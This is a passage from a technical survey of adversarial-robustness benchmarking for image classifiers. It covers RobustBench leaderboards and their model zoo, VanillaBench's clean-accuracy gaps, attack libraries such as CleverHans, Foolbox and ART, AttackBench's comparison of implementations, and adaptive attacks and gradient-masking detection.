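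*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) gives a higher top score of 75.28% because it uses the AutoAttack column, where the larger MeanSparse model ranks first. That model ranks second by best known accuracy, with 73.10%. On the other three leaderboards, MeanSparse models also rank first under AutoAttack but second or third by best known accuracy. By best known accuracy, the top score has risen from 66.56% in 2021 to 73.71%. If the leaderboard had ranked models by AutoAttack alone, the differential-equation defence would have led from 2021 until 2024, with a score seven points above its best known accuracy.

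The leading score has not changed since 2024. RobustBench still ranked the 73.71% model first in April 2026, Wang listed it first in June, and Bunzel found no model from after 2024 on any of the four leaderboards. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked the project in September 2025, the code had last changed on 31 March 2025. The project was not archived and had six open issues, so it was still available and accepting submissions, but activity had slowed.

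The leaderboards also lack some important results. Wang and colleagues reported 71.0% on ImageNet, 11.4 points above the earlier record, but the highest AutoAttack score in Bunzel's copy of the ImageNet leaderboard is 62.12%. Researchers still treat the site as a standard, and in September 2026 *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* called it the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness. The top-ranked model on RobustBench is now the best of those submitted by about 2024, and its score may be well below the best published result.

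### The model zoo

Before RobustBench, a researcher who wanted to test an attack on ten defences had to get ten sets of code working. One network might take pixel values from 0 to 1 and another might take values normalised by mean and standard deviation, so the same ε would allow different changes to the image. Each model in RobustBench's model zoo does any conversion internally, so the attack always works on ordinary pixel values. Users load a model with two lines of code by giving its name, dataset and threat model.

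Processing outside the model can still change results. In May 2022 Croce and colleagues found that their ImageNet corruption test had been resizing and cropping images that were already the right size. Correcting this swapped the top two models in the ranking. They also warn that ImageNet accuracies may vary slightly with the installed software version.

The zoo holds fewer models than the leaderboards list, because authors can keep their models private and some models have not been added. The current documentation lists 75 robust CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞ in the zoo, compared with 98 on the leaderboard. All models in the zoo use PyTorch, and most are free to reuse under the MIT licence.

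The collection is partly meant for testing new attacks on more varied models. For years, researchers tested new ℓ∞ attacks mainly on two well-known defences, the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues and a 2019 successor called TRADES. Some attacks may have become specialised in those networks as a result. When Croce and colleagues wrote their paper, the best attack on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was only 0.03 percentage points ahead of the next best. That is a difference of three images in a test set of 10,000, which is little evidence of how the attacks would perform on other models.

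The zoo also makes it possible to study what else changes when a model becomes robust. Croce and colleagues used it to measure several properties:

- Calibration. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Most robust models are underconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21% for the ℓ∞ models and 70% for the worst, compared with 4% for an ordinary model. Rescaling the confidences removed much of the difference but not all of it.
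- Privacy leakage. An attacker can try to guess from a model's confidence whether a particular image was in its training data. Earlier work had found that adversarial training makes this easier. The larger collection gave mixed results, and some robust models leaked less than an ordinary one. Leakage depended mainly on how much better a model did on training images than on test images, and had no strong correlation with robust accuracy.
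- Transfer. Adversarial examples made for one robust model often fool another, and those made for ordinary models often fool both kinds. Examples made for robust models rarely fool ordinary ones. An attacker preparing images on a substitute therefore has to consider what kind of model it is.
- Other kinds of change. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary model was 74.4% accurate, while three robust models scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Averaged over all corruptions, adversarial training does help.

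*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether robust models categorise images as people do. It used four robust ImageNet models, two of them from the RobustBench zoo. For each pair of models, the researchers used an image generator to search for pictures that the two models confidently placed in different categories, which gave 1,008 images in total. Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with ten judging each image.

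The four models matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made to divide them. The overall average has to be about 50%, because two models disagree on each image and a person's choice always agrees with exactly one of them. Only the differences between models are informative, and no model did clearly better than the others. A model that categorised images as people do should have matched them about as well as they matched each other, and the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

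Reznik and colleagues then tested 17 more models from RobustBench that had not been used to make the images. On average, these models agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree with people noticeably more often. The images lay far outside the small perturbation limits used in the models' training, so the result doesn't contradict their robustness scores.

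Reznik and colleagues started with the 24 highest-ranked models. They removed seven because these were the same as the two RobustBench models already in use, variants of them, or built on them. Treating all 24 as independent would have overstated the evidence.

### VanillaBench and the cost in clean accuracy

RobustBench lists a robust model's clean accuracy next to its robust accuracy, but gives little indication of how accurate the model would have been without adversarial training. RobustBench includes one ordinary network for comparison with the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models. VanillaBench adds more such comparisons for all 186 robust models on the four leaderboards. For each model Bunzel calculates:

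accuracy gap = clean accuracy of the robust model − clean accuracy of the ordinary reference

A gap of −8 means the robust model is eight percentage points less accurate than the reference on unchanged images. The general references come from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. They are the best ordinary model, the median model, the median of the ten best and the best model published up to the same year as the robust one. Bunzel also looked up the accuracy of an ordinary model with the same architecture, or a similar one where no figure was available. The table gives averages over all robust models on each leaderboard.

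| | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | ImageNet, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust models | 98 | 20 | 38 | 30 |
| Clean accuracy | 87.49% | 91.79% | 66.61% | 73.12% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 53.44% | 76.36% | 32.12% | 46.69% |
| Gap to best ordinary model | −12.01 | −7.71 | −29.47 | −17.88 |
| Gap to median of ten best | −11.79 | −7.50 | −27.19 | −16.73 |
| Gap to median model | −11.41 | −7.11 | −24.34 | −9.48 |
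| Gap to best up to the same year | −11.92 | −7.70 | −29.40 | −17.76 |
| Gap to same or similar architecture | −7.59 | −3.50 | −17.47 | −8.52 |
| Gap to same architecture only | −7.92 (41 models) | −4.04 (9) | −13.96 (10) | −8.52 (30) |

Some captions in the paper are inconsistent with these figures. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, although the average is 87.49%.

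The accuracy gap between a robust model and the best ordinary model shows how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing the robust one. It is a poor measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary model may also have a better architecture or much more training data. Comparing models with the same architecture gives a closer estimate of that loss, with an average between about 4 and 14 points, depending on the leaderboard.

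Even these figures are approximate. Bunzel found a reference for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of those references come from a similar architecture, not the same one. WideResNet-70-16 had no published ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, so Bunzel used 95.34% from the smaller WideResNet-40-8. As a result, one robust model on the ℓ2 leaderboard appears 0.40 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. None of the nine ℓ2 models with a direct match is more accurate than its reference. On CIFAR-100, only ten of the 38 models have a direct match, so the average of −13.96 rests on few cases. All 30 ImageNet matches count as direct, although some of the robust models use modified versions of the standard architecture.

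The reference accuracy also depends on how the ordinary model was trained. Bunzel uses 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while the one in RobustBench has 94.78%. That difference alone would change the measured accuracy loss from robust training by more than a percentage point. Bunzel suggests training robust and ordinary models under the same protocol, which would remove this uncertainty.

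The largest gap in clean accuracy between a robust CIFAR-10 model and the best ordinary one is 54.77 points, for the network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%. The smallest under ℓ∞ is 4.27 points, for a system that combines a robust network with an ordinary one. The gap is generally smaller for newer models. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.56% clean accuracy, about 25 points below the best ordinary model up to that year, and those from 2024 averaged 77.35%, about 14 points below.

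### Are the perturbation budgets realistic?

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong. It alters images so much that even simple detectors recognise nearly all of them, and a system with such a detector could reject them before they did any harm. The paper also finds that AutoAttack, unlike other attacks, becomes less effective as image resolution increases. If so, results on 32-by-32-pixel images may be a poor guide to robustness on larger images.

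The detection result doesn't show that detection prevents attacks in practice, because AutoAttack doesn't try to find images that look normal to a detector. To show that, researchers would have to test the detector against an attacker who knows about it and tries to fool both it and the classifier at once.

Croce and colleagues give a different reason for using small budgets. They argue that changes within these budgets should leave an image's correct label the same, so a classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake, even if another program could detect the alteration. This is persuasive for a classifier used alone, but a larger system might be safe without a robust classifier if its detector withstood attackers who knew how it worked.

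Croce and colleagues regard robustness within an ℓ∞ limit as necessary but not sufficient, and they caution that a good RobustBench score does not guarantee safety in real use. Real attackers can ignore that limit and rotate an object, change its colours or put a sticker on it. A model with a high score may fail against any of these changes.

The benchmark is also a poor tool for comparing models that have had no adversarial training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of many qualities of image classifiers, repeats the objection about detection and reports that AutoAttack reduced nearly all the models without adversarial training to less than 10% accuracy, which left too little difference between them to be useful. The study therefore used weaker attacks, FGSM and PGD, for its main comparison and reported AutoAttack results separately.

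## Reference implementations of attacks and defences, and how they differ

RobustBench runs the same attack code on every model it ranks. Researchers who test a new defence themselves often take their attacks from a library. Reference implementations are meant to give everyone the same program, but programs with the same name are quite different from one library to another.

### CleverHans, Foolbox and ART

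CleverHans was an early attempt to standardise the implementation of each attack. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) argue that if every group writes its own attack, nobody can tell whether high accuracy comes from a robust model or a weak attack. They also claim that researchers who use CleverHans can be sure that high accuracy means a robust model. That claim is too strong, because a shared attack makes two results comparable, but if the attack is weak, both results will overstate the models' robustness.

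Version 2.1.0 of the library has eleven attacks, including FGSM and PGD. Developers can also use them to produce adversarial examples for training. Users choose and prepare the test data themselves, so anyone publishing a result has to report the data and how it was prepared, as well as the attack settings and the version number.

Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, chose a different measure. Their attacks look for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image, and the model's robustness is the average over all images:

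R = (1/n) × the sum of ρ(xᵢ), where ρ(xᵢ) is the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model on image xᵢ

No practical method finds the smallest possible adversarial perturbation, so the Foolbox paper recommends running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation that any of them finds. This was difficult because many attacks had no public code, or code for only one machine learning framework, and implementations of the same attack differed in their details. Foolbox therefore offered more than 15 attacks through one interface that worked with six frameworks.

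CleverHans and the 2017 version of Foolbox implement even the simplest attack, FGSM, differently. In CleverHans, FGSM alters each image by an amount the user sets, so it measures how many images the model still classifies correctly at that budget. Foolbox searches for the smallest step that makes the model misclassify the image, so it measures how much each image has to change.

IBM developed the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues wrote it for researchers benchmarking attacks and defences, and for developers combining several defences in a working system (*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.4.0*, 2018). That version had ten evasion attacks, which alter a model's input. By March 2026 the library had more than 55 attacks and 30 defences, according to Cankurt (*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, 2026). They now also cover tampering with training data, copying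 models and extracting private information. IBM Research's *A Unified Framework for Generative AI Safety* lists support for neural networks and for decision-tree libraries such as XGBoost.

Armory is a testbed for whole experiments. The US defence research agency DARPA funded it through GARD, a programme on defences against adversarial attacks. A configuration file names the dataset, model, attack, defence and metric, and Armory runs the experiment in a container, a packaged software environment that behaves the same way on different machines. Attacks and defences follow ART's interface, so a tester can swap one attack or defence for another. Using Armory removes many differences between laboratories, such as software versions and data preparation. Armory can't correct a weak attack, because an experiment that uses ART's version of an attack also uses ART's default settings unless the tester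 changes them.

### Defence code and trained models

Libraries supply defences as code that users apply to their own models, while RobustBench's model zoo supplies finished models.

CleverHans 2.1.0 has one defence, adversarial training. Its training function replaces the usual loss with the average of two losses, one on ordinary images and one on adversarial versions of them. The 2017 report on Foolbox describes no defences at all. ART 0.4.0 has many more:

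- Some change the training. Besides adversarial training, ART can add noisy copies of the images or make the target labels slightly less certain.
- Some change each image before the model classifies it, for example by blurring it, compressing it as a JPEG file or reducing the number of levels a pixel value can take.
- Detectors try to recognise adversarial examples so that the system can reject them.

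A trained model has fixed weights, so different groups can attack the same model and compare their results. Defence code has no robust accuracy of its own, because two groups that run the same adversarial training function on different networks or data get different models, and each has to measure the robustness of its own. A developer protecting a new model needs the code, while a researcher testing a new attack is usually better off with trained models, which also save the researcher from having to train them.

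Inclusion in a library is not evidence that a defence works. ART 0.4.0 includes thermometer encoding, JPEG compression and total variance minimisation, all of which Athalye and colleagues had already broken. These methods are still useful as test cases for new attacks, but a developer could easily mistake them for effective protection.

### ART in 2026

ART is still used and updated, but its development has slowed. Cankurt dates version 1.20.1, still the newest in March 2026, to July 2025. Good First Issue's statistics page for the project, *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, lists a code change on 12 December 2025.

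Updates can make old results harder to reproduce. ART 1.20.0 dropped support for two older frameworks, TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, along with any attacks that existed only for them, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*. Anyone repeating an experiment with one of those attacks needs an older version of ART.

Two security notices from 2026 describe flaws in ART's component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine learning jobs on clusters of computers. Both apply to every ART version up to 1.20.1. Debian's *CVE-2026-31228* describes how an attacker can hide code in the text that names a loss function, and the component will run it. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes how an attacker can hide the code in a model file instead. The second flaw is a problem for a benchmark, since testing other people's defences means loading their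 model files.

### How AttackBench compares implementations

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to test attacks, including different versions of the same attack, under equal conditions. The final version of their paper, from April 2025, covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations. Implementations are counted separately for each norm, with 6 for ℓ0, 21 for ℓ1, 42 for ℓ2 and 33 for ℓ∞. The code comes from the attacks' original authors and from six libraries: CleverHans, Foolbox, ART, AdvLib, TorchAttacks and DeepRobust.

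On CIFAR-10, every implementation attacked five models on the full test set: an ordinary network, one with obfuscated gradients, and three that used different forms of robust training. On ImageNet, 35 implementations attacked one ordinary and three adversarially trained models on 5,000 images. There were therefore 510 combinations of implementation and model on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet, or 650 in all, although the paper gives a total of 815.

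Each attack may use a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. To enforce the limit without editing the attacks' code, Cinà and colleagues place the model inside a wrapper that counts the passes. According to the paper's first version, once an attack has used its 2,000 passes on an image, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running but makes no further progress.

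The wrapper also keeps the closest adversarial example found so far, whatever the attack itself returns. Many attack programs return the image from their last step, which may be worse than an earlier one. Suppose an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.4 but finishes at distance 0.6. If the budget is 0.5, a user who checks only the returned image will count the attack as a failure, while AttackBench records 0.4. This is a fair way to judge the search, but a library can score well in AttackBench and still give worse results to someone who runs it directly.

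Attacks such as PGD work within a fixed perturbation budget, so AttackBench runs them at up to ten budgets per image. It halves the budget after a success and doubles it after a failure until both have occurred, then narrows the range by testing values in between. The runs share the 2,000 passes.

### Robustness evaluation curves and optimality

Each attack on each model produces a curve of robust accuracy against ε, called a robustness evaluation curve. A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner, so the area under it is smaller. If every attack succeeds eventually, this area equals the average size of the perturbations found, with images the model already gets wrong counted as zero. This area is therefore close to the measure Rauber and colleagues proposed for Foolbox.

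Areas from different models are not comparable, because a model with higher clean accuracy or greater robustness has a larger area under any attack. Cinà and colleagues therefore compare each attack with the best known result on the same model. For every image, they take the smallest perturbation that any attack in the benchmark found, and they draw a second curve from these. The budget at which the second curve reaches zero is ε₀. If A is the model's clean accuracy, then:

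local optimality = (A × ε₀ − area for this attack) / (A × ε₀ − area for the best known result)

The product A × ε₀ is the area of a box that contains both curves. An attack that finds nothing within ε₀ leaves accuracy at A throughout, so its area fills the box and its score is 0. An attack that matches the best known result on every image scores 1. (The paper's formula prints robust accuracy at ε₀ where its text describes clean accuracy. The text must be right, because the best known curve is zero at ε₀.)

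Suppose the clean accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10, so the box has an area of 9. If the attack's area is 4 and the best known area is 3, local optimality is (9 − 4)/(9 − 3) = 5/6, or about 0.83. Global optimality is the attack's average local optimality over all models on a dataset.

The score depends on which attacks are in the benchmark. A new attack that finds smaller perturbations improves the best known curve and lowers the other attacks' scores, even though their code has not changed. The score also depends on the most resistant image, because that image sets ε₀. If a single image among 10,000 raised ε₀ from 10 to 20 in the example, the two areas would hardly change, but the score would rise to (18 − 4)/(18 − 3), or about 0.93. The order of attacks on one model is therefore more informative than the size of the gaps between them.

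The table shows the attack with the highest global optimality for each norm.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | Score | ImageNet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | σ-zero | 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | Auto-PGD | 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and Auto-PGD | 92.9% | DDN | 98.6% |
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD, targeted | 97.6% | Auto-PGD, targeted | 99.2% |

The other three attacks in the table, σ-zero, PDPGD and DDN, are minimum-norm attacks. None of the leading attacks uses a fixed step size, and in nearly all of them the size of the step does not depend on the size of the gradient. No attack reaches 100%, so each misses some smaller perturbations that another attack finds, which supports using ensembles.

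The highest-scoring attack is not always worth the extra time it takes. For ℓ1 attacks on ImageNet, Auto-PGD scores 0.7 points higher than PDPGD but takes about three times as long.

Most of the top-ranked implementations in AttackBench come from AdvLib, Foolbox and the original authors' code, and less consistently from ART, CleverHans and DeepRobust. Members of the AttackBench team also wrote AdvLib, σ-zero and DDN. The team has published its code, so others can check the ranking, but a rerun by an outside group would make it more convincing.

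### Why the same attack gets different scores

For ℓ1, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in AdvLib but 26% in ART. The gap is much smaller for ℓ∞. The table gives averages over the five CIFAR-10 models. AdvLib and the original code gave similar results, so they share a row.

| Norm | Version | Optimality | Success with unlimited budget | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
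| ℓ1 | Original and AdvLib | 90.9% | 100% | 775 | 755 |
| ℓ1 | ART | 25.6% | 98.8% | 822 | 354 |
| ℓ∞ | Original and AdvLib | 97.5% | 100% | 775 | 755 |
| ℓ∞ | ART | 77.5% | 94.5% | 1,037 | 504 |

ART's version still finds an adversarial example for almost every image, but the perturbations are much larger than necessary. Under ℓ1, checking that the attack works at a very large budget would hardly reveal this problem.

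Cinà and colleagues trace the gap to the number of random starting points. ART uses five by default, while AdvLib and the original code use one. If each of the ten budgets is allotted 200 passes and every start uses all 200, five starts take 1,000 passes at one budget. The limit of 2,000 then runs out after two budgets, before the search reaches small perturbations.

The score of 26% therefore depends partly on how AttackBench runs the attack. With a single fixed budget and no limit on passes, extra restarts can only help, because the attack keeps any success it finds. Someone who used ART's version that way would not necessarily have overestimated a model's robustness. But the default setting could give badly misleading results to a researcher who compares attacks using the same amount of computation, or who searches for the smallest perturbation with limited computing time.

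The loss function can matter as much. For ℓ∞ on ImageNet, Auto-PGD scores 97.0% in AdvLib and only 39.1% in the original code. The original uses cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib uses the DLR loss, which still works when logits are large. These scores are averages over four models, and even two complete failures would lower the average by only 50 points, so the 57.9-point gap can't come from just one or two models. The loss is a likely cause, but Cinà and colleagues don't report a test that changes only the loss, and the two versions scored about the same on CIFAR-10.

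Wasted passes are another cause. FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack, an older minimum-norm method, need the gradient of the difference between two logits. Some versions compute the gradient of each logit separately and subtract, which takes two backward passes. Subtracting the logits first gives the same answer in one. If both versions have the same limit on passes, the wasteful one reaches it sooner.

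ART's version of DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary, used 1,341 backward passes under ℓ2, against 255 for Foolbox's. It took about 15 times as long and scored lower (32.3% against 40.6%). Foolbox has weak implementations too. Its version of the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary, succeeded on only 38% of images under ℓ1 even with no limit on how much it could change them. A working attack should succeed on every image under those conditions.

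Cinà and colleagues advise users to check an implementation carefully before relying on it. Running it beside the original code on one model with a known result would expose many of these differences, but not a weakness that both versions share.

### Programming errors and repairs

Cinà and colleagues count five programming errors in the attacks they tested. The main text of the paper describes three, all of which make the program crash:

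- The original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes unless every image in the batch is misclassified at the start.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks crashes when an image in the batch has a label equal to the number of classes, because the program looks for an entry beyond the end of a list.
- The ℓ0 version in Foolbox of FMN, a fast minimum-norm attack, can make the same kind of indexing error when it moves an image back into the allowed region.

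They also found that only AdvLib lets a fixed-budget attack use a different budget for each image. Omitting this feature is not an error, but it makes searching for the smallest perturbation slower.

Crashes waste time but rarely produce a wrong result, because the user notices them. Unsuitable default settings do more damage because the program finishes normally and returns a plausible figure. The AttackBench team suggests on its website that faulty attacks may have inflated results in published papers. AttackBench ranks attacks but does not re-test those papers' claims, so it gives no estimate of how many are wrong.

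There is little sign that the AttackBench findings led to repairs. The final paper lists the same three crashes as the first version a year earlier and mentions no fixes. ART's release notes in NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.19.1* list three fixes, none to Auto-PGD's restarts. One corrects text in AutoAttack's output, and another makes PGD move its data to the right processor. The notes for version 1.20.0 list no fixes. ART's maintainers may not consider five restarts an error, since that setting is valid and suits a different kind of test.

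### Should a reference copy reproduce a bug?

Suppose the original code for an attack contains a bug that weakens it, and a published defence kept 60% accuracy under that code. A library that copies the bug will reproduce the 60%, but the defence's accuracy may drop to 50% when tested with a library that fixes the bug.

The lower figure is the tighter upper bound, so for measuring robustness the library should correct the bug. But the correction can make comparisons with the published defence misleading. A new defence that keeps 55% under the corrected attack will seem worse than the old one at 60%, although the old one would keep only 50% in the same test. Running the corrected attack on both models is the best solution, but it requires the old trained model. If that model is no longer available, testing the new defence with the old version of the attack at least gives a like-for-like comparison.

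Libraries can make this possible by keeping old versions available and marking the change clearly. When a bug fix changes a benchmark result, Papernot and colleagues raise the first part of CleverHans's version number, for example from 2.1.0 to 3.0.0, while Rauber and colleagues raise the second part of Foolbox's version number. Readers can therefore compare CleverHans results if the first number matches, and Foolbox results if the first two match, provided that the papers report the version number.

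Other bugs make an attack look too strong, for example by letting it exceed the perturbation budget. Images that exceed the budget are not adversarial examples under the stated threat model, so the published accuracy may be lower than the true value. Reproducing such a bug can help explain an old figure, but nobody should use it to test a new model.

Many differences between versions are not bugs. If AdvLib had copied the original Auto-PGD exactly, it would probably have kept the cross-entropy loss, and its ImageNet score might have been much lower. Here it makes sense to offer the stronger setting as the default and the original as an option, and to document the difference. Nicolae and colleagues did some of this documentation in their guide to ART, which explains each attack's settings and points out where the code departs from the usual method.

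## When a fixed test is not enough

Even an error-free attack library runs the same attacks on every model. A defence may have a weakness that none of them exploits, in which case someone has to write an attack specifically for that defence.

An adaptive attack is designed against one particular defence by someone who knows how it works. The attacker reads the defence's paper and code, works out why the usual attacks fail and changes the loss, the gradient or the search accordingly. For example, if a defence rejects images that a detector flags, the attacker can add the detector's score to the loss and search for images that fool both the detector and the classifier. Attacks that only adjust themselves as they run, such as Auto-PGD, are not adaptive in this sense. Auto-PGD shortens its steps when progress stalls, but it follows the same procedure on every model and requires no knowledge of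 the defence.

### Two studies of published defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner gave the best-known demonstration in their 2018 study of obfuscated gradients, which broke seven of nine ICLR defences, one of them only partly. Each cause of obfuscation needed a different technique. They replaced non-differentiable operations with smooth approximations and averaged over random choices. Where the gradient vanished or exploded in a very deep computation, they rewrote the problem in other variables so that the gradient no longer had to pass through it. The other two defences both used adversarial training.

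Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences published at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS whose inventors had tried to evaluate them adaptively, and circumvented all thirteen. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

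The result shows that inventors are poor attackers of their own defences. An inventor whose attack fails has a publishable result and little reason to keep trying, unlike an outsider. The thirteen defences were chosen to illustrate different strategies, so the result doesn't mean that every defence of the period would have failed. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that by March 2025 later analyses had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

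### The argument against a fixed test

The case against relying on a fixed test such as AutoAttack has four steps:

1. The test is public, so anyone can run it on a defence before publishing.
2. Researchers revise their defences until the score is good.
3. A defence can score well by making the attacker's search fail, even though adversarial examples within the budget still exist.
4. A good score therefore doesn't show that the defence is robust.

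The conclusion follows from the third step alone. Publicity and revision make the problem worse, because they lead researchers to select for errors that would otherwise be occasional accidents. Suppose a group trains twenty versions of a defence, all with a true robust accuracy of 50%. AutoAttack overstates each version's accuracy by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest score will, on average, be about 1.9 points above the mean of the twenty, although no version is better than the others. That difference is larger than the gap between many neighbours on a leaderboard, and it arises without anyone trying to cheat.

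Papers seldom list the versions their authors discarded, so there is little direct evidence on how much revising goes on. The evidence that defences can block the search is much stronger. Besides the two studies above, Croce and colleagues point to a deliberately trivial defence, described for an earlier contest, that defeats gradient-based attacks and some black-box ones.

A defence can also mask its gradients unintentionally. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews a 2025 finding that this happens under some training settings with TRADES, one of the two defences on which researchers usually tested new attacks. It also covers an attack called Margin Decomposition, which did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Margin Decomposition was designed for models where one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the rest and pulls the search in a poor direction.

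### What RobustBench does about it

Croce and colleagues agree that measuring robustness generally requires adaptive attacks, but in their documentation they call such evaluations very time-consuming and "not standardized by definition". They argue that a fixed test can be accurate for most models if the benchmark restricts which models it accepts.

The admission rules exclude the most common kinds of defence that block an attack's search. The warning flag is meant to catch models that satisfy these rules but still mislead gradient-based attacks. Outside evaluations address the problem of researchers tuning a defence against AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues invite them because nobody can tune a defence against an attack that has not been written yet.

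The test is still public, and keeping it secret would stop others from reproducing the scores. But Croce and colleagues say they would adopt a new standard attack if it consistently beat AutoAttack on many models with a similar amount of computation. Tuning against the old test would then be somewhat less useful.

For ordinary adversarially trained models, the fixed test seems to miss little. In 2021, the top three CIFAR-10 entries had also been tested by their developers with a further attack, MultiTargeted. Robust accuracy under the two attacks combined was only 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack alone. This is limited evidence, because MultiTargeted is also a general-purpose attack, not one written for those defences.

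Outside evaluations are the most valuable part of the reply but the least dependable, because they need volunteers and arrive only after a defence has entered the ranking. The earlier RobustML site could not find enough volunteers. Most entries have never faced a determined attacker, and for those a "best known" figure equal to AutoAttack's may just mean that nobody has tried to lower it.

### The model by Xiao and colleagues

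The warning flag exists because of one entry, the CIFAR-10 defence whose output jumps abruptly. Xiao and colleagues published this defence, called k-winners-take-all, in 2020. It keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are among the largest and make the output jump, so the gradient at one point poorly predicts the output a short distance away.

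AutoAttack lowered the model's robust accuracy from the claimed 52.4% to 18.50%, and Square Attack, which does not use gradients, accounted for more than ten points of that drop. A white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has and more, so on a normal model Square Attack should find hardly anything the white-box attacks missed.

Croce and colleagues set the threshold for the warning at a drop of 0.2 percentage points, which is 20 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images or 10 of the 5,000 used for ImageNet. The drop for the model by Xiao and colleagues was at least fifty times the threshold.

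Running Square Attack with 30 restarts then broke 60% of the images that had survived AutoAttack, which left 7.40%. Square Attack is a random search, so a run can fail on a vulnerable image by chance, and each restart gives it another try. Croce and colleagues call this a simple adaptive attack. It only just qualifies, because they ran more of an attack that was already working, without writing new code or using any detail of the defence's design. Tramèr and colleagues, who had the same defence among their thirteen, went further and estimated the general slope of the loss by sampling many points around the image, which smooths out the jumps.

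The flag can miss a problem, as it did with the MeanSparse models. It compares Square Attack with the gradient-based attacks, so a defence that defeats both does not trigger the flag.

### Finding out why an attack failed

A more general approach is to examine the failed attack itself. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) defines six automatic checks on how a gradient-based attack behaved, each with a suggested fix.

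| Indicator | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is missing or zero | Use a smooth approximation of the operation responsible |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes when the same image goes in again | Average over many runs |
| Silent success | The search found an adversarial example but returned a later image that fails | Return the best image found |
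| Incomplete optimisation | The search was still making progress when it stopped | Use more steps or a better step size |
| Transfer failure | The images fool the model on which the attacker computed them, but not the defended one | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss or the model used to compute gradients |

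These checks give researchers a specific fault to repair instead of a vague instruction to try harder. AttackBench's wrapper, for instance, corrects the fault called "silent success". Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on more than 15 models in three application areas. But a clean result on all six indicators shows only that the search ran properly, and a different search might still succeed.

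Talluri's AUTO-ART, from April 2026, tries to detect masked gradients before the expensive attacks begin. It combines three signals and flags a model when at least two of them exceed a threshold:

- the average length of the loss gradient with respect to the image, with a threshold of 0.1
- the difference between white-box and black-box results, with a threshold of 0.15
- how much the gradient changes when a little noise is added to the image, with a threshold of 0.1

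Talluri reports that the system detected 11 of 12 known cases of gradient masking, or 92%, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 100%. Each case changes the rate by more than eight percentage points. Even that wide interval is too favorable to the detector, because Talluri chose the gradient threshold to reach at least 92% on those same 12 cases. The figure therefore measures how well the detector fits cases it had already seen, and a fair test would need new ones.

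The paper doesn't list the twelve cases or give a false-alarm rate. That rate matters because a detector that flagged every model would find all twelve cases and be useless. The abstract describes the result differently, as masking correctly identified in 92% of flagged configurations. That would measure how often an alarm is right rather than what share of the masking cases the detector finds.

The gradient signal is also odd, because the formula as printed flags large gradients, while one common form of masking makes the gradient vanish. The model with oversized logits, whose gradient rounded to zero at almost every pixel, would score close to zero and pass this check. The other two signals might still flag it.

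In a trial on ten models from RobustBench, Talluri flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy. Both flags may be false alarms, because low robust accuracy isn't evidence of masking. A weak model with good gradients has it too. Talluri also mistakenly lists three of the ten models with robust accuracies that belong to other models in the documentation by Croce and colleagues. For example, an entry named Pang2022 has the 71.07% of Peng2023, while the leaderboard gives the Pang model 63.35%.

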